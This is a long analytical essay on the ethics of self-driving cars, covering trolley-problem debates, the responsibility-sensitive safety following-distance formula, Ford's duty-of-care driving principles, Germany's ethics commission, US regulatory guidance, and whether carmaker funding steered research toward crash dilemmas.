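In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids argue that trolley cases differ from real crashes in morally important ways. For example, trolley cases leave out who caused the danger and whether a carmaker owes its passengers special protection. Keeling replies that no set of imagined cases gives a complete answer, and that other morally relevant factors don't make the difference between killing and letting die irrelevant.

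Nyholm and Smids also say that reasoning about risk differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling replies with the standard theory of decisions under risk, in which the best action a is the one with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = cr(w₁)u(x₁) + cr(w₂)u(x₂) + … + cr(wₙ)u(xₙ)

Each w is a way the world might be, and cr(w) is the car's degree of belief that the world is that way. The action's outcome in that world is x, and u(x) is the moral value of that outcome. Suppose the car estimates a 2% chance that a pedestrian will step into the road. Its sensors and software can supply that estimate, but they cannot determine how bad it would be to hit the pedestrian compared with jolting the passengers. Keeling thinks trolley cases help to settle these values. Roff also starts from the fact that the mathematics doesn't supply them, but draws the opposite conclusion about trolley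 cases.

This reply assumes that cases whose outcomes are known for certain can reveal everything that matters about risk. An action that is sure to kill one particular person and an action that gives each of 100 people a 1% chance of dying both have an expected death toll of one, but someone might reasonably prefer to spread the danger. Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough to include such considerations, but a dilemma in which everyone's fate is known cannot show how much weight they should have.

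Himmelreich also objects that trolley verdicts suit software with explicit rules, whereas engineers increasingly use neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data. Keeling partly concedes this point. The philosopher Derek Leben had proposed that a car choose the action under which the person least likely to survive has the best chance. If swerving left two people with survival chances of 90% and 20%, and braking left them with 50% and 40%, Leben's car would brake, because 40% is higher than 20%. But a real car is unlikely to know these chances, or even how many people a crash involves. Keeling accepts that the objection is decisive against algorithms like this one.

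Keeling defends a different use of trolley cases by distinguishing a decision procedure, a method of deliberating, from a criterion of rightness, which explains why an act is right. A utilitarian may judge acts by the happiness they produce and still advise people to be grateful and kind instead of calculating. In the same way, a moral principle could guide a car's designers without appearing as a rule in the software. His example, a principle from the philosopher Frances Kamm, permits a death that is part of the event that saves a larger number, as in Thomson's bystander case, but not a death that is merely a means of saving them, as in the footbridge variant. Keeling does not work out which design decision this principle would change.

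Himmelreich's remaining objection is that people disagree about moral principles, so society needs a compromise rather than a philosopher's answer. Keeling agrees that any solution needs broad public acceptance, but denies that acceptance is enough, since the public might choose an immoral rule. He adds that most people accept laws against murder and theft, which rest partly on moral arguments. The comparison is not very reassuring, because people largely agree about murder but not about how much danger a passenger should accept to protect a pedestrian. In an interview with Bodnar (2019), *A scientist’s opinion*, Lin similarly calls the programming a political decision that needs public support, but adds that the public is not always right.

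### Principles for designers, not instructions for cars

Keeling's concession separates two uses of crash dilemmas. Treating them as instructions is hard to defend, because a car would need to know things that a trolley case simply stipulates. Using them to test principles is more promising. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, assumes that one should divert the trolley to save five people, but still concludes that a car should not swerve to avoid someone unless it can do so without putting others at risk. Lawlor bases this conclusion on how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed on the road. An engineer could adopt this rule without ranking potential victims. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, says the usefulness of the comparison with trolleys is controversial among those who have written about it.

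Researchers can study dilemmas for their principles without neglecting other issues. *The New Trolley Problem*, which follows Keeling, replies to critics that there is room to discuss both. Keeling says that questions such as who is responsible for harm, and how to limit the dangers of introducing the cars, need at least as much attention as the dilemmas.

Lin's chapter also asks about hacking, the loss of privacy, the future of insurance companies, and whether advertisers might influence a car's route so that it passes their shops. He expects some drivers to cut in front of self-driving cars, knowing that the cars will brake. These topics take up about a page, and crash cases fill most of the rest of the chapter. Bonnefon and colleagues, who defend the study of crash dilemmas, acknowledge that the dilemmas had almost become synonymous with the ethics of self-driving cars and threatened to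 crowd out more central questions, such as overall safety.

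## The view that traffic law and careful driving settle the matter

Many engineers, carmakers and lawyers think society has already answered the question of whom a car should hit. In their view, a car should drive so that conflicts seldom arise, meet its legal duties to everyone on the road, and never rank one life above another. Most critics and defenders of crash dilemmas treat the question as open, though they disagree about how much attention the cases deserve.

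### What Google and Mercedes-Benz said

Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem'* quotes Andrew Chatham, an engineer at X, the research division of Google's parent company. Chatham said that in millions of miles the cars had never had to choose "between the baby stroller or the grandmother". He said such a choice would usually mean the engineers had made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier, so a programmer who wanted to save lives should work on preventing that mistake. If the choice did come up, the answer was almost always to "slam on the brakes", because the system's information is most reliable for what is directly in front of the car, and its control is more precise when braking than when swerving. Chatham allowed for exceptions in extreme situations, but Davnall argues that braking in a straight line is always the less risky choice.

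In October 2016, *Save the driver, says Benz* (Taylor, 2016) quoted Christoph von Hugo, Mercedes-Benz's manager of driver assistance and active safety, as saying that a car which can be sure of saving one person should "save the one in the car". He reasoned that a car could sacrifice itself to spare people outside, but in a complex situation nobody knows what will happen to them next. He added that 99% of the engineering work went into preventing such situations. Morris (2016) reported in *Fortune* that the company's cars would save their occupants even if pedestrians died as a result.

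Daimler, the parent company, then issued a correction, which Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* reproduces. Daimler said that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives, that it had made no decision in favour of occupants, and that choosing one person over another would be illegal in Germany. It also complained that *Car and Driver*, which had run the interview, had misquoted von Hugo and left out some of his words. Taylor's version contains a sentence about uncertainty that is missing from the passage Jalopnik reprinted from *Car and Driver*, but that sentence explains why the car would protect its occupants, so it does not help Daimler's case.

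Ganesh argues that the industry benefited from talk of crash dilemmas, yet both companies tried to end it. Jalopnik explained that a carmaker would want to because promising to save the passengers sounds monstrous and promising to save the pedestrians puts off buyers. But von Hugo also said that the technology would be far better than the average driver, and Ganesh and Bogost think the debate encouraged that sort of assumption.

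### A formula for following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, defined careful driving mathematically in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They began by arguing that test driving alone cannot prove a car safe. They put the human record at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and thought the public would expect a machine to be a thousand times safer. To demonstrate that, a company would need about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour, and would have to start again after every change to the planning software. On the same figures, human drivers cover about 30 million miles between fatal accidents, so Google's few million miles without a dilemma are little evidence of how rare dilemmas are.

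Their alternative, responsibility-sensitive safety, is a set of rules that engineers can check by proof. It interprets the duty of care, the requirement in tort law to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. A car should:

- keep from running into the vehicle ahead;
- not cut in recklessly;
- wait for others to yield, even when it has the right of way;
- take care where it cannot see far;
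- avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another.

For the first rule, they calculate the smallest safe gap from a worst case. The car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes some time to respond, and may even be accelerating during that time, before it brakes as well. The gap must be at least

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/2b − v₂²/2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ the speed of the car in front, ρ the response time and a the greatest acceleration during it. The car behind then brakes at a rate of at least b, and the car in front brakes at a rate of at most B.

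Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The car behind covers 20 metres during the response time, plus 1 metre from accelerating, and then needs 60.5 metres to stop from its new speed of 22 metres per second. The car in front stops in 25 metres. The safe gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres, or nearly three seconds of driving.

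Whenever the gap becomes too small, the car behind must respond in the way the formula assumes until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved by induction that a car which always does this will never hit the one ahead, because it starts from a safe gap and no collision can happen between one safe moment and the next. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a program that checks mathematical proofs to confirm the result for cars following one another.

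The guarantee holds only if the car in front never brakes harder than B. To rule out every surprise, a designer would have to assume that car could stop instantly, which would raise the gap in the example to 81.5 metres. Assuming instead that the car behind could brake at 6 rather than 4, with B still at 8, would shrink the gap to about 36 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, because very cautious values stop traffic from flowing. They want regulators to set the numbers. Choosing B is also an ethical decision about routine driving, because it determines how much danger people should accept in order to travel, and crash dilemmas would not help with that decision.

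### A car does something in every crash

A car that follows these rules perfectly can still be in a crash. If it is surrounded by traffic on a motorway, it cannot avoid another car that drives into it, so responsibility-sensitive safety guarantees only that the car will not cause an accident. It requires an evasive manoeuvre when one is available, but it does not explicitly cover situations where every manoeuvre ends in a collision.

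One of this position's leading advocates accepts the main objection to it. Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford, said in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that companies may fairly say they are not programming trolley problems, but that the public may also fairly ask what the car would do in one. Its response will either be designed or result from rules written for other purposes. A car that always brakes in its lane, for example, will sometimes hit the person in front of it and spare the person on the pavement. Daimler could truthfully deny that it had decided to favour occupants and still sell a car that tended to protect them.

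The objection shows that a company ought to know how its car behaves in crash dilemmas, which it could partly find out by simulation. Philosophers may still have been wrong to give these dilemmas so much attention.

### The duty of care to each road user

Gerdes developed his own answer with staff at Ford, a carmaker with an obvious interest in the result. Ford has a policy of always obeying the law, and the project began with the question of whether that policy should apply to self-driving cars. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out the resulting principles in order of priority:

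1. The car keeps its duty of care to each road user. It may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
2. The car may break a traffic rule if a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, obeying the rule would do greater harm, and breaking it breaches no duty to anyone else.
3. Otherwise the car obeys every explicit rule, including speed limits that human drivers routinely exceed.
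4. Where a rule calls for judgment, the car may do what keeps traffic moving, as long as the risk is reasonable. It may cross into the opposite lane to get round a double-parked vehicle, for example, if the law allows drivers to do so to pass an obstruction.

The second principle follows the necessity defence, in which a defendant admits breaking the law but argues that doing so was the only reasonable way to prevent a greater harm. A California judge wrote that a citizen need not "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code" by driving slowly to hospital. Texas's highest criminal court held that a driver may leave the lane to some degree to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane.

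To turn the principles into software, D'Amato and colleagues put margins around the car. The duty-of-care margin is the smallest acceptable distance from another road user, given the speed, the road surface and what that person can reasonably be expected to do. The collision margin is at or just beyond the bodywork.

Suppose a cyclist swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane road with a double yellow line, and the software predicts a collision. It then works through these options:

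1. It looks for a path that avoids the cyclist, keeps the full duty-of-care margin around everyone and obeys the traffic code.
2. If there is none, it accepts a smaller margin around the cyclist, but around nobody else, and still obeys the code.
3. If that would not prevent the collision, it may cross the double yellow line, provided that the other lane is clear and it can return to lawful driving or reach a safe state afterwards.
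4. If a car is coming the other way, it stays in its lane and brakes and steers as hard as it can, even though it may hit the cyclist.

Gerdes defends the last step by saying that the oncoming driver has obeyed the rules and can expect to travel safely. He also thinks nobody can predict the injuries well enough to justify bringing that driver into the crash. He adds that a manufacturer whose car killed one person to save five would probably face significant liability.

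The principles give clear answers to two of Lin's cases. When heavy objects fall from a truck, both motorcyclists are outside the conflict, so the car brakes in its lane regardless of who is wearing a helmet. When the school bus comes round the bend partly in the car's lane, the car brakes rather than driving off the cliff, because its manoeuvre has to end in a safe state. Unlike Leben's algorithm, the software does not have to estimate anyone's chance of survival.

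But the principles count even a slight collision as harm, and they forbid the car to enter another driver's margin at all. The car might therefore hit the cyclist at speed when it could have squeezed past an oncoming lorry without touching it. Whether this happens depends on the size of the margin, which is chosen for ordinary driving. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that too large a margin could rule out useful evasive manoeuvres, and they consider the following distance in responsibility-sensitive safety considerably larger than the law requires.

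Resolving a conflict with whoever created it seems fair to a driver who runs a red light, but less fair to a small child who runs after a ball. If two people step into the lane at once, both are part of the conflict, and the principles do not determine which of them the car should avoid.

D'Amato and colleagues cite Thomson to support the view that rights take priority over the greater good. But Thomson also thought that the bystander may turn the trolley towards the one workman, who is as much outside the conflict as the oncoming driver. The strict ban on involving outsiders would therefore forbid what she allowed in the original case.

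In *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes also applies the duty of care to the question of how safe is safe enough, which Smith considered fundamental. He argues that the social contract for human drivers already contains the answer, which is to act reasonably, keep a lookout, and control the vehicle's speed and motion. This standard is workable for a single encounter, but it does not determine how many encounters may go wrong over millions of trips. Nor does it determine whether cyclists may bear more of the remaining risk than passengers, which is the problem of risk distribution that Bonnefon and colleagues raise.

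### Germany's ethics commission

A German government commission that included car-industry executives reached similar conclusions. The transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed it in July 2016, and it presented 20 rules in June 2017 (Luetge, 2017, *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving*). Its 14 members included Renata Jungo Brüngger, the Daimler board member for integrity and legal affairs, and Ulrich Eichhorn, Volkswagen's head of research and development (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017). Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge, led the commission, which also included law professors, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, and the heads of a motoring club and a consumer federation.

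Four of the rules deal directly with dilemmas and unavoidable accidents:

- **Rule 5** requires designers to prevent dilemmas from arising, for instance through better sensors and brakes, defensive driving, or limits on where the car may operate.
- **Rule 7** puts human life before animals and property.
- **Rule 8** holds that a true choice between one life and another depends too much on the particular situation for anyone to program an ethically unquestionable answer.
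- **Rule 9** forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who do not.

The ban on personal features conflicts with what many people have said in surveys. It closely matches the statement Daimler issued in October 2016, while Jungo Brüngger was on the commission. The commission had a strong legal reason of its own for the ban, although the match might suggest influence. In a 2006 case about shooting down hijacked aircraft, Germany's constitutional court had ruled that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others.

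The commission distinguished that case from programming a car before anyone knows who the victims will be, which it compared to compulsory vaccination. Six people might be on a road, one on one side and five on the other, with each equally likely to be the one alone. A car programmed to hit the larger group would give each of them a five in six chance of being hit. Programming it to hit the smaller group would cut that chance to one in six, so all six have reason to prefer this programming. The commission allowed this argument only if the programming reduces everyone's risk equally. Real traffic seldom meets that condition, since someone who cycles alone will be in the smaller group more often than someone who takes the bus.

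The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It reached no consensus on cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many to save. In the Technical University of Munich's *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies*, Luetge, a business ethicist who sat on the commission, discussed a case in which a child appears in front of a car on a cliff road. He said programmers may not sacrifice the driver, so the car should brake as effectively as possible. He also thought a car should not kill one person to avoid grazing several.

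Rule 8 also raises a problem for anyone who looks to court judgments for answers. A court judges a driver's actions afterward, knowing the circumstances, and may excuse a driver who unlawfully killed one person to save others, whereas a programmer has to write a general rule beforehand. Gerdes and the Ford staff largely avoid this problem because they use the necessity defence to excuse crossing a line or speeding, never to excuse harming an outsider.

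Only one of the commission's five working groups dealt with unavoidable harm. The others covered data, the interaction between drivers and machines, the wider ethical context, and responsibility for software and infrastructure. Executives from two carmakers took part, yet the commission looked at a much wider range of questions than the debate in the headlines. This counts against the idea that industry involvement necessarily directs attention to crash dilemmas, although a government commission differs from a research grant.

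In August 2017 the German government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. In 2021 the German parliament added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. The section requires a self-driving car's accident-avoidance system to prevent and reduce harm, give human life the highest priority, and not weigh lives by personal characteristics. It leaves open whether a car may hit one person to spare several.

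### The American request

In September 2016 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked companies to address "ethical considerations" as one of 15 areas in a safety assessment. It was concerned with conflicts between safety, mobility and obeying the law, and between the safety of people in different cars. It asked companies to be open about how they developed methods for resolving these conflicts, and to include input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users. The request also applied to cars that steer and control their speed while a human supervises.

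NHTSA's *Accelerating the Next Revolution in Roadway Safety* summed up the ethics item as how companies program vehicles to deal with "conflict dilemmas on the road". The policy itself also listed 28 skills for normal driving, including merging, following other cars, yielding to pedestrians and leaving cyclists enough room, but put them under "automation function". The regulator addressed both, but classified dilemmas as ethics and everyday driving as engineering. This is good evidence for the modest version of the framing claim, that people worked on questions about everyday driving without thinking of them as ethics.

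The request lasted a year, until NHTSA replaced the policy with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* in September 2017. According to a government filing on OMB.report, the new guidance dropped ethical considerations, along with privacy and registration. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, welcomed the change in *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance* and attributed it to the lack of consensus on an ethical framework, which is the group's explanation rather than the regulator's. In 2025, NHTSA announced in the Federal Register that it was seeking approval to continue collecting companies' voluntary disclosures under the 2017 guidance for another three years.

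## Who paid for the research, and whether the money steered it

Between 2012 and 2022, carmakers and organisations close to them funded a good deal of work on the ethics of self-driving cars. Three tests help show whether this funding steered researchers towards crash dilemmas: whether it came before researchers took up the dilemmas, whether public and charitable funders also supported work on them, and whether sponsored work favoured them. The table lists the main projects and events, one of which supported the Moral Machine, an online survey from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that asks the public to judge crash dilemmas.

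| Work or event | Year | Who paid or hosted | Amount | Effect on crash dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villa Ladenburg project and book | 2012–15 | Daimler and Benz Foundation | About €1.5 million | Advanced in one chapter, ignored in most |
| Lin's year in Gerdes's Stanford laboratory | 2013–14 | Sabbatical; companies supported the laboratory | No figure published | Advanced |
| Surveys for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* | 2015 | French research funds, University of Oregon, Reid Hoffman | No figure published | Advanced |
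| Symposium on law and ethics | 2015 | Daimler | No figure published | One topic among three |
| Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, a supporter of the Moral Machine | 2017 | Foundations and wealthy individuals | $27 million for the whole fund | Advanced |
| Ingolstadt workshop | 2017 | Audi | No figure published | Mixed: guests included advocates and a critic |
| "Ethical Algorithms in Autonomous Vehicles" | 2017 | US National Science Foundation | $556,000 | Advanced, with other topics |
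| Munich ethics institute | 2019 | Facebook | $7.5 million over five years | Ignored in its stated aims |
| "SocAIty" study | 2021 | Audi | No figure published | Opposed as the main agenda |
| Gerdes's driving principles | 2022 | Joint work with Ford staff | No figure published | Opposed ranking victims |

### Grants, memberships, advice and vehicles

Only the Villa Ladenburg project was a carmaker-linked research grant in the ordinary sense of money for work on stated questions. The Daimler und Benz Stiftung, a charitable foundation, supported a core team of four, including Chris Gerdes of Stanford, and the team brought in about twenty other researchers. The foundation announced the results in *Gesellschaft, Mobilität und Zukunft* (2015). It called the project's book independent of interest groups, but the chairman of its council, Thomas Weber, also sat on Daimler's management board.

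At Stanford, companies mostly paid for membership. The university's automotive research centre, which Gerdes helped to found, described the terms in *Stanford's Automotive Affiliates Program* (2012). Each member paid $32,000 a year, so the 17 members then would have brought in $544,000. The fees covered staff, events and the building, not particular studies. But members could choose some workshop topics, and the centre urged them to arrange research directly with Stanford's laboratories. General Motors joined in May 2013 to find ideas and recruit students, according to MotorwayAmerica's *GM joins Center for Automotive Research at Stanford* (2013).

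HeraldNet's *What are the 'ethics' of self-driving cars?* reported that some 30 companies were funding Gerdes's laboratory by 2015. Self-driving Audis, Nissans and Fords filled the garage, and Ford had donated transmissions. Engineers need equipment like this to test a manoeuvre, so a carmaker can influence who is able to study driving, although a philosopher can write about a crash dilemma without a car.

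Lin spent the academic year 2013–14 in the laboratory. A profile in his university's magazine, Lloyd's *Patrick Lin*, calls the year a sabbatical and says that he gave "ethics counsel" to Google, Tesla, Nissan, the insurer State Farm, and the Daimler and Benz Foundation. "Ethics counsel" could mean anything from a paid contract to a single afternoon talk. His university page, Cal Poly's *Patrick Lin*, lists talks at Nissan, Bosch, Tesla and Google between February and May 2014. None of the selected grants on that page came from a carmaker, though two were for work on self-driving cars, from the National Science Foundation (2015–17) and Stanford's engineering school (2016–19).

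Ford also appointed Gerdes safety adviser to its self-driving subsidiary in November 2020, according to Ford Authority's *Chris Gerdes Joins Ford Autonomous Vehicles LLC As Safety Advisor* (2020). He was therefore already advising the company when he and its staff published their driving principles in 2022.

Published funding statements only partly show who paid for the research and whether the money influenced it. Lin's chapter in the Villa Ladenburg book has no funding acknowledgement, but the foundation funded the book, according to the German edition, *Autonomes Fahren* (2015). Bonnefon and colleagues declared French research funding, internal money from the University of Oregon, and support from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, but named no carmaker.

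### One chapter in 32

The English edition, *Autonomous Driving* (Maurer, Gerdes and colleagues, 2016), has 32 chapters, and only two mention ethics in their titles. Lin's chapter consists largely of crash dilemmas. The other, by Gerdes and Sarah Thornton, is about turning ethical rules into control software. According to its section headings, as listed in a library catalogue, it covers whether software should treat a traffic law as a fixed constraint or as a cost to weigh against others.

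By this count, one of the 32 chapters (3%) is mainly about dilemmas, or two (6%) if Gerdes and Thornton's is included. Lin's chapter takes up 17 of about 700 pages. Other contributors may mention dilemmas in passing, but their chapters cover subjects such as machine perception, freight, land use, and communication between self-driving cars and human drivers. Bryant Walker Smith, who complained in 2015 about the attention given to the trolley problem, wrote the chapter on regulation and the risk of inaction.

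The Daimler und Benz Stiftung gave dilemmas more prominence in its publicity than the book did. In its press release, the foundation listed the questions that self-driving cars raise, starting with dilemma situations, for which it said a car would need a kind of "decision ethics", and followed them with sensors, freight and legislation. A reporter who read only the release could easily have concluded that dilemmas were the main subject. The foundation may have helped make dilemmas prominent while paying for very little research on them.

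### From trains to cars

Allen and colleagues applied the trolley problem to driverless trains in 2006, and Smith used a version of it for cars in 2012. After that, the dilemma spread through the press and academic work as follows:

- In November 2012, the psychologist Gary Marcus described a car on a bridge in *The New Yorker*. The car can swerve and risk its owner's life, or keep going and endanger 40 children on a school bus. Boing Boing's *Google's driver-less cars and robot morality* (2012) repeated the case the same month.
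- In July 2013, Lin published an essay in *Wired*, *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier Than You Think* (2013), which Smith reposted on a Stanford website. An essay in *The Atlantic* followed in October.
- In November 2013, during his Stanford year, Lin spoke at the automotive research centre. The following February he lectured to the Villa Ladenburg project, and then visited Nissan, Bosch, Tesla and Google.
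- In 2014, the transport researcher Noah Goodall published a chapter on machine ethics and self-driving cars, and had a journal article on ethical decisions in crashes forthcoming.
- In May 2015, the foundation presented its book. From June to November, Bonnefon and colleagues ran the surveys that they published in *Science* the next year.

In his chapter, Lin credits the school-bus case to Marcus and to his own *Wired* essay. So he had published on the subject, and used one of its best-known cases, before his first recorded talk to the industry. His only earlier recorded contact with the industry was a ride in Google's car at a Stanford conference, which he described at the start of the essay. But he credits the choice between an eight-year-old girl and an 80-year-old grandmother to his lecture for the Villa Ladenburg project. He may therefore have first presented at least one of his dilemmas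 at an event that a carmaker's foundation supported.

Stanford was receiving car-industry money well before this research began. The Center for Automotive Research at Stanford opened in 2008 and moved into the Volkswagen Automotive Innovation Lab in 2010. In 2012, the centre listed research on wireless charging, the law on self-driving cars and the habits of electric-car drivers, but no project on ethics.

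Gerdes told HeraldNet that ethics had seemed "a bit of a fringe topic" until George Bekey emailed him in about 2012. Bekey had written the navy-funded study of military robots with Lin and Keith Abney. By this account, someone from robot ethics brought the subject to a laboratory with industry support, and any earlier funding that helped lead to this came from the US Navy.

These dates make it unlikely that carmakers' money started the debate about crash dilemmas, but it may have helped the debate spread. Smith noticed in late 2014 that everyone was asking him whom a car should kill. By then Lin had spoken to several companies, but the press had also been writing about the question for two years, so the dates don't show how much each contributed.

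The 2016 paper by Bonnefon and colleagues cites Goodall's chapter and Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines*, but nothing by Lin. They may have read Lin without citing him, but this suggests that their surveys did not grow out of his chapter, which the foundation had funded. Goodall's chapter, however, was indirectly connected to the industry through Sven Beiker, the executive director of Stanford's automotive research centre, who co-edited the volume in which it appeared.

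### What public and charitable funders chose

Public and charitable funders supported research on crash dilemmas at least as readily as carmakers did. The National Science Foundation granted $556,000 to the University of Massachusetts Lowell, Manhattan College and Cal Poly, according to Bolkan's *Researchers Land Nearly $600,000 to Study Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*. The project's leader, the philosopher Nicholas Evans, explained it with a dilemma: a car programmed to minimise deaths would drive its only passenger off the road to spare two people in another car, but few people would buy such a car.

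The team planned to develop ethical algorithms and model their effects on health. It would also study cybersecurity, the role of insurers, and how many cars would have to drive themselves before accidents fell. This public grant resembled the Villa Ladenburg project in that a dilemma helped introduce a much broader programme of work.

The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund began in January 2017 with $27 million, as Robohub's *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative on AI ethics* (2017) reported. The money came from the Knight Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation, the Omidyar Network, Hoffman, and the investor Jim Pallotta. This money also arrived after Rahwan's group at MIT had begun studying moral problems with self-driving cars.

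Hoffman's support shows that charitable and industry money are not always separate. In February 2018 he joined the board of Aurora, a self-driving car company, when the venture capital firm in which he was a partner invested in it. Korosec (2018) reported the appointment in *Self-Driving Car Startup Aurora Could Start a 'Renaissance in the Transportation Industry'*. By then Hoffman had supported Rahwan's work on the 2016 paper and helped to pay for the fund.

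In their 2016 paper, Bonnefon and colleagues warned that forcing self-driving cars to sacrifice their passengers for the greater good might delay the cars' adoption and so cause more deaths than it prevented. A carmaker could use this argument against regulation, but no carmaker was among the paper's declared funders. A finding that helps an industry is therefore weak evidence that the industry paid for it.

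The comparison between funders is rough because it involves few projects, and researchers usually propose their own topics, so a grant shows only what a funder was willing to accept. Public funders may also have followed a fashion that industry attention had encouraged. Even so, the comparison gives little support to the claim that car-industry money steered researchers toward crash dilemmas. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who declared no industry funding in 2016, built much of their joint work on dilemmas. About 30 companies supported Gerdes's laboratory, yet most of the papers in Stanford Dynamic Design Lab's *Ethical Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* are about controlling a car and planning its path.

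### What the sponsored work favoured

Daimler brought more than 100 experts to its September 2015 symposium in Frankfurt, where crash dilemmas were discussed but did not dominate. Automotive World's *Daimler organizes symposium on "Autonomous Driving, Law and Ethics"* lists the topics as liability, data protection, and ethical questions about unexpected traffic situations. The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, who sat on a Daimler advisory board, asked in his keynote whether the driver, the owner or the manufacturer is responsible for what the car does.

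Audi invited people from both sides of the debate to its workshop in Ingolstadt on 27 and 28 April 2017. It released photographs of Rahwan with Smith and of Shariff with Kate Darling, a robot ethics researcher at MIT. In June, Audi reported that its chief executive, Rupert Stadler, had told a United Nations conference that neither a human nor a machine could solve a dilemma. The company also said it would press ahead with research partnerships.

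By 2021 Audi was publishing criticism of the dilemmas. Audi's *The 2021 "SocAIty" study* gathered the views of 19 experts on law, trust and data security. One of them, Christoph Luetge (also spelled Lütge), a member of the German ethics commission, said "we're not going to get very far" if the debate kept focusing on whom to avoid first. Audi reported that the experts wanted to base ethical principles on realistic situations, though it accepted that discussing dilemmas was unavoidable.

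Stephen Zoepf, executive director of the Stanford centre, took a similar view. In Stanford News' *Stanford scholars, researchers discuss key ethical questions self-driving cars present*, he called agonising over the trolley problem "not productive" and said the more important question was how much risk society would accept. Gerdes agreed. He had said that the ethics of self-driving cars "revolve around trolley-car problems", but WardsAuto's *Autonomous Cars Will Need Ethics, Morals and NASCAR Mode*, which reported the remark, explains that in practice this had more to do with when to cross a double yellow line. His later work with Ford used legal duties to avoid ranking victims.

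Lin is the main exception among researchers with industry contacts. The trolley problem was usually one of the first examples in his talks to engineers, according to Stanford CIS's *Would You Pull the Trolley Switch?*. But Stanford CIS's *Philosophers are building ethical algorithms to help control self-driving cars* describes him as one of the few philosophers who also looked beyond it. Lin said in Stanford CIS's *Morality, ethics of a self-driving car* that some carmakers "simply deny that ethics is a real problem".

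The industry's projects gave crash dilemmas some attention and sometimes argued against them. If the companies steered the debate at all, it was probably towards law, public trust and the technology itself. They had commercial reasons to do so, as the 2016 dispute over Mercedes-Benz's remarks showed. Sponsorship is as much a reason to distrust criticism of crash dilemmas as it is to distrust work in favour of them.

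This applies to Luetge, who made his remark in a carmaker's study and whose Munich institute began with Facebook's money. Facebook makes no cars, and he had served on the German commission before the gift. TUM, his university, said Facebook supported the institute "without further specifications". But Quiñonero Candela (2019), in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*, wrote that the company hoped to offer an industry perspective on research proposals. Even without formal conditions, this could give a sponsor some influence while researchers are choosing their questions.

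### How sponsorship shifts questions in other fields

Researchers in other fields have more evidence about this kind of influence. In *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018) reviewed studies of how companies affect the choice of research questions. According to the University of Sydney (2018), they found 36 articles, 19 of which showed that industry tends to favour questions about products, processes or activities that companies can sell. Because the review maps existing research, these figures do not measure how many industry-funded projects have a distorted agenda. Fabbri and colleagues concluded that corporate interests can draw research away from the questions that matter most for public health.

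An earlier study by Fabbri of projects sponsored by food companies shows how this can happen. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, 40% of the projects studied lack of exercise as a health risk, and only 10% studied highly processed food. Lack of exercise does harm people's health, so the researchers need not have been dishonest. But many studies of exercise and few of processed food could make obesity look less like the food companies' responsibility. Ganesh suspects that crash dilemmas distract people in a similar way.

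However, if carmakers behaved like the companies in the review, they would mainly have funded research that helped them sell cars. Much of the Villa Ladenburg book fits this description, with four chapters on acceptance, including one on consumer perceptions and branding strategies, and four on law and liability. Audi likewise says that its initiative should support acceptance of new technologies. A sponsorship effect is therefore more likely to appear in research on acceptance than in research on crash dilemmas, although the public also has good reasons to want acceptance and liability studied.

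The wider evidence is mixed. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites some studies that found working with companies skews academic agendas, and others that found no significant skew. It also warns that researchers in interviews may overlook outside influences on their own choices. This limits how much weight to give Gerdes's account of how he became interested in ethics, or Lin's belief that someone else would soon have connected the trolley problem with cars.

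### Press attention, journals and careers

Researchers could study crash dilemmas without rich sponsors such as carmakers. Bonnefon and colleagues paid 25 cents to each of the 1,928 participants in their six surveys, a total of $482, not counting fees or any payments to people they excluded for failing an attention check. Experiments on how a car should overtake a cyclist usually need a vehicle or a good simulator, so carmakers may have had more influence on research into routine driving than on research into dilemmas.

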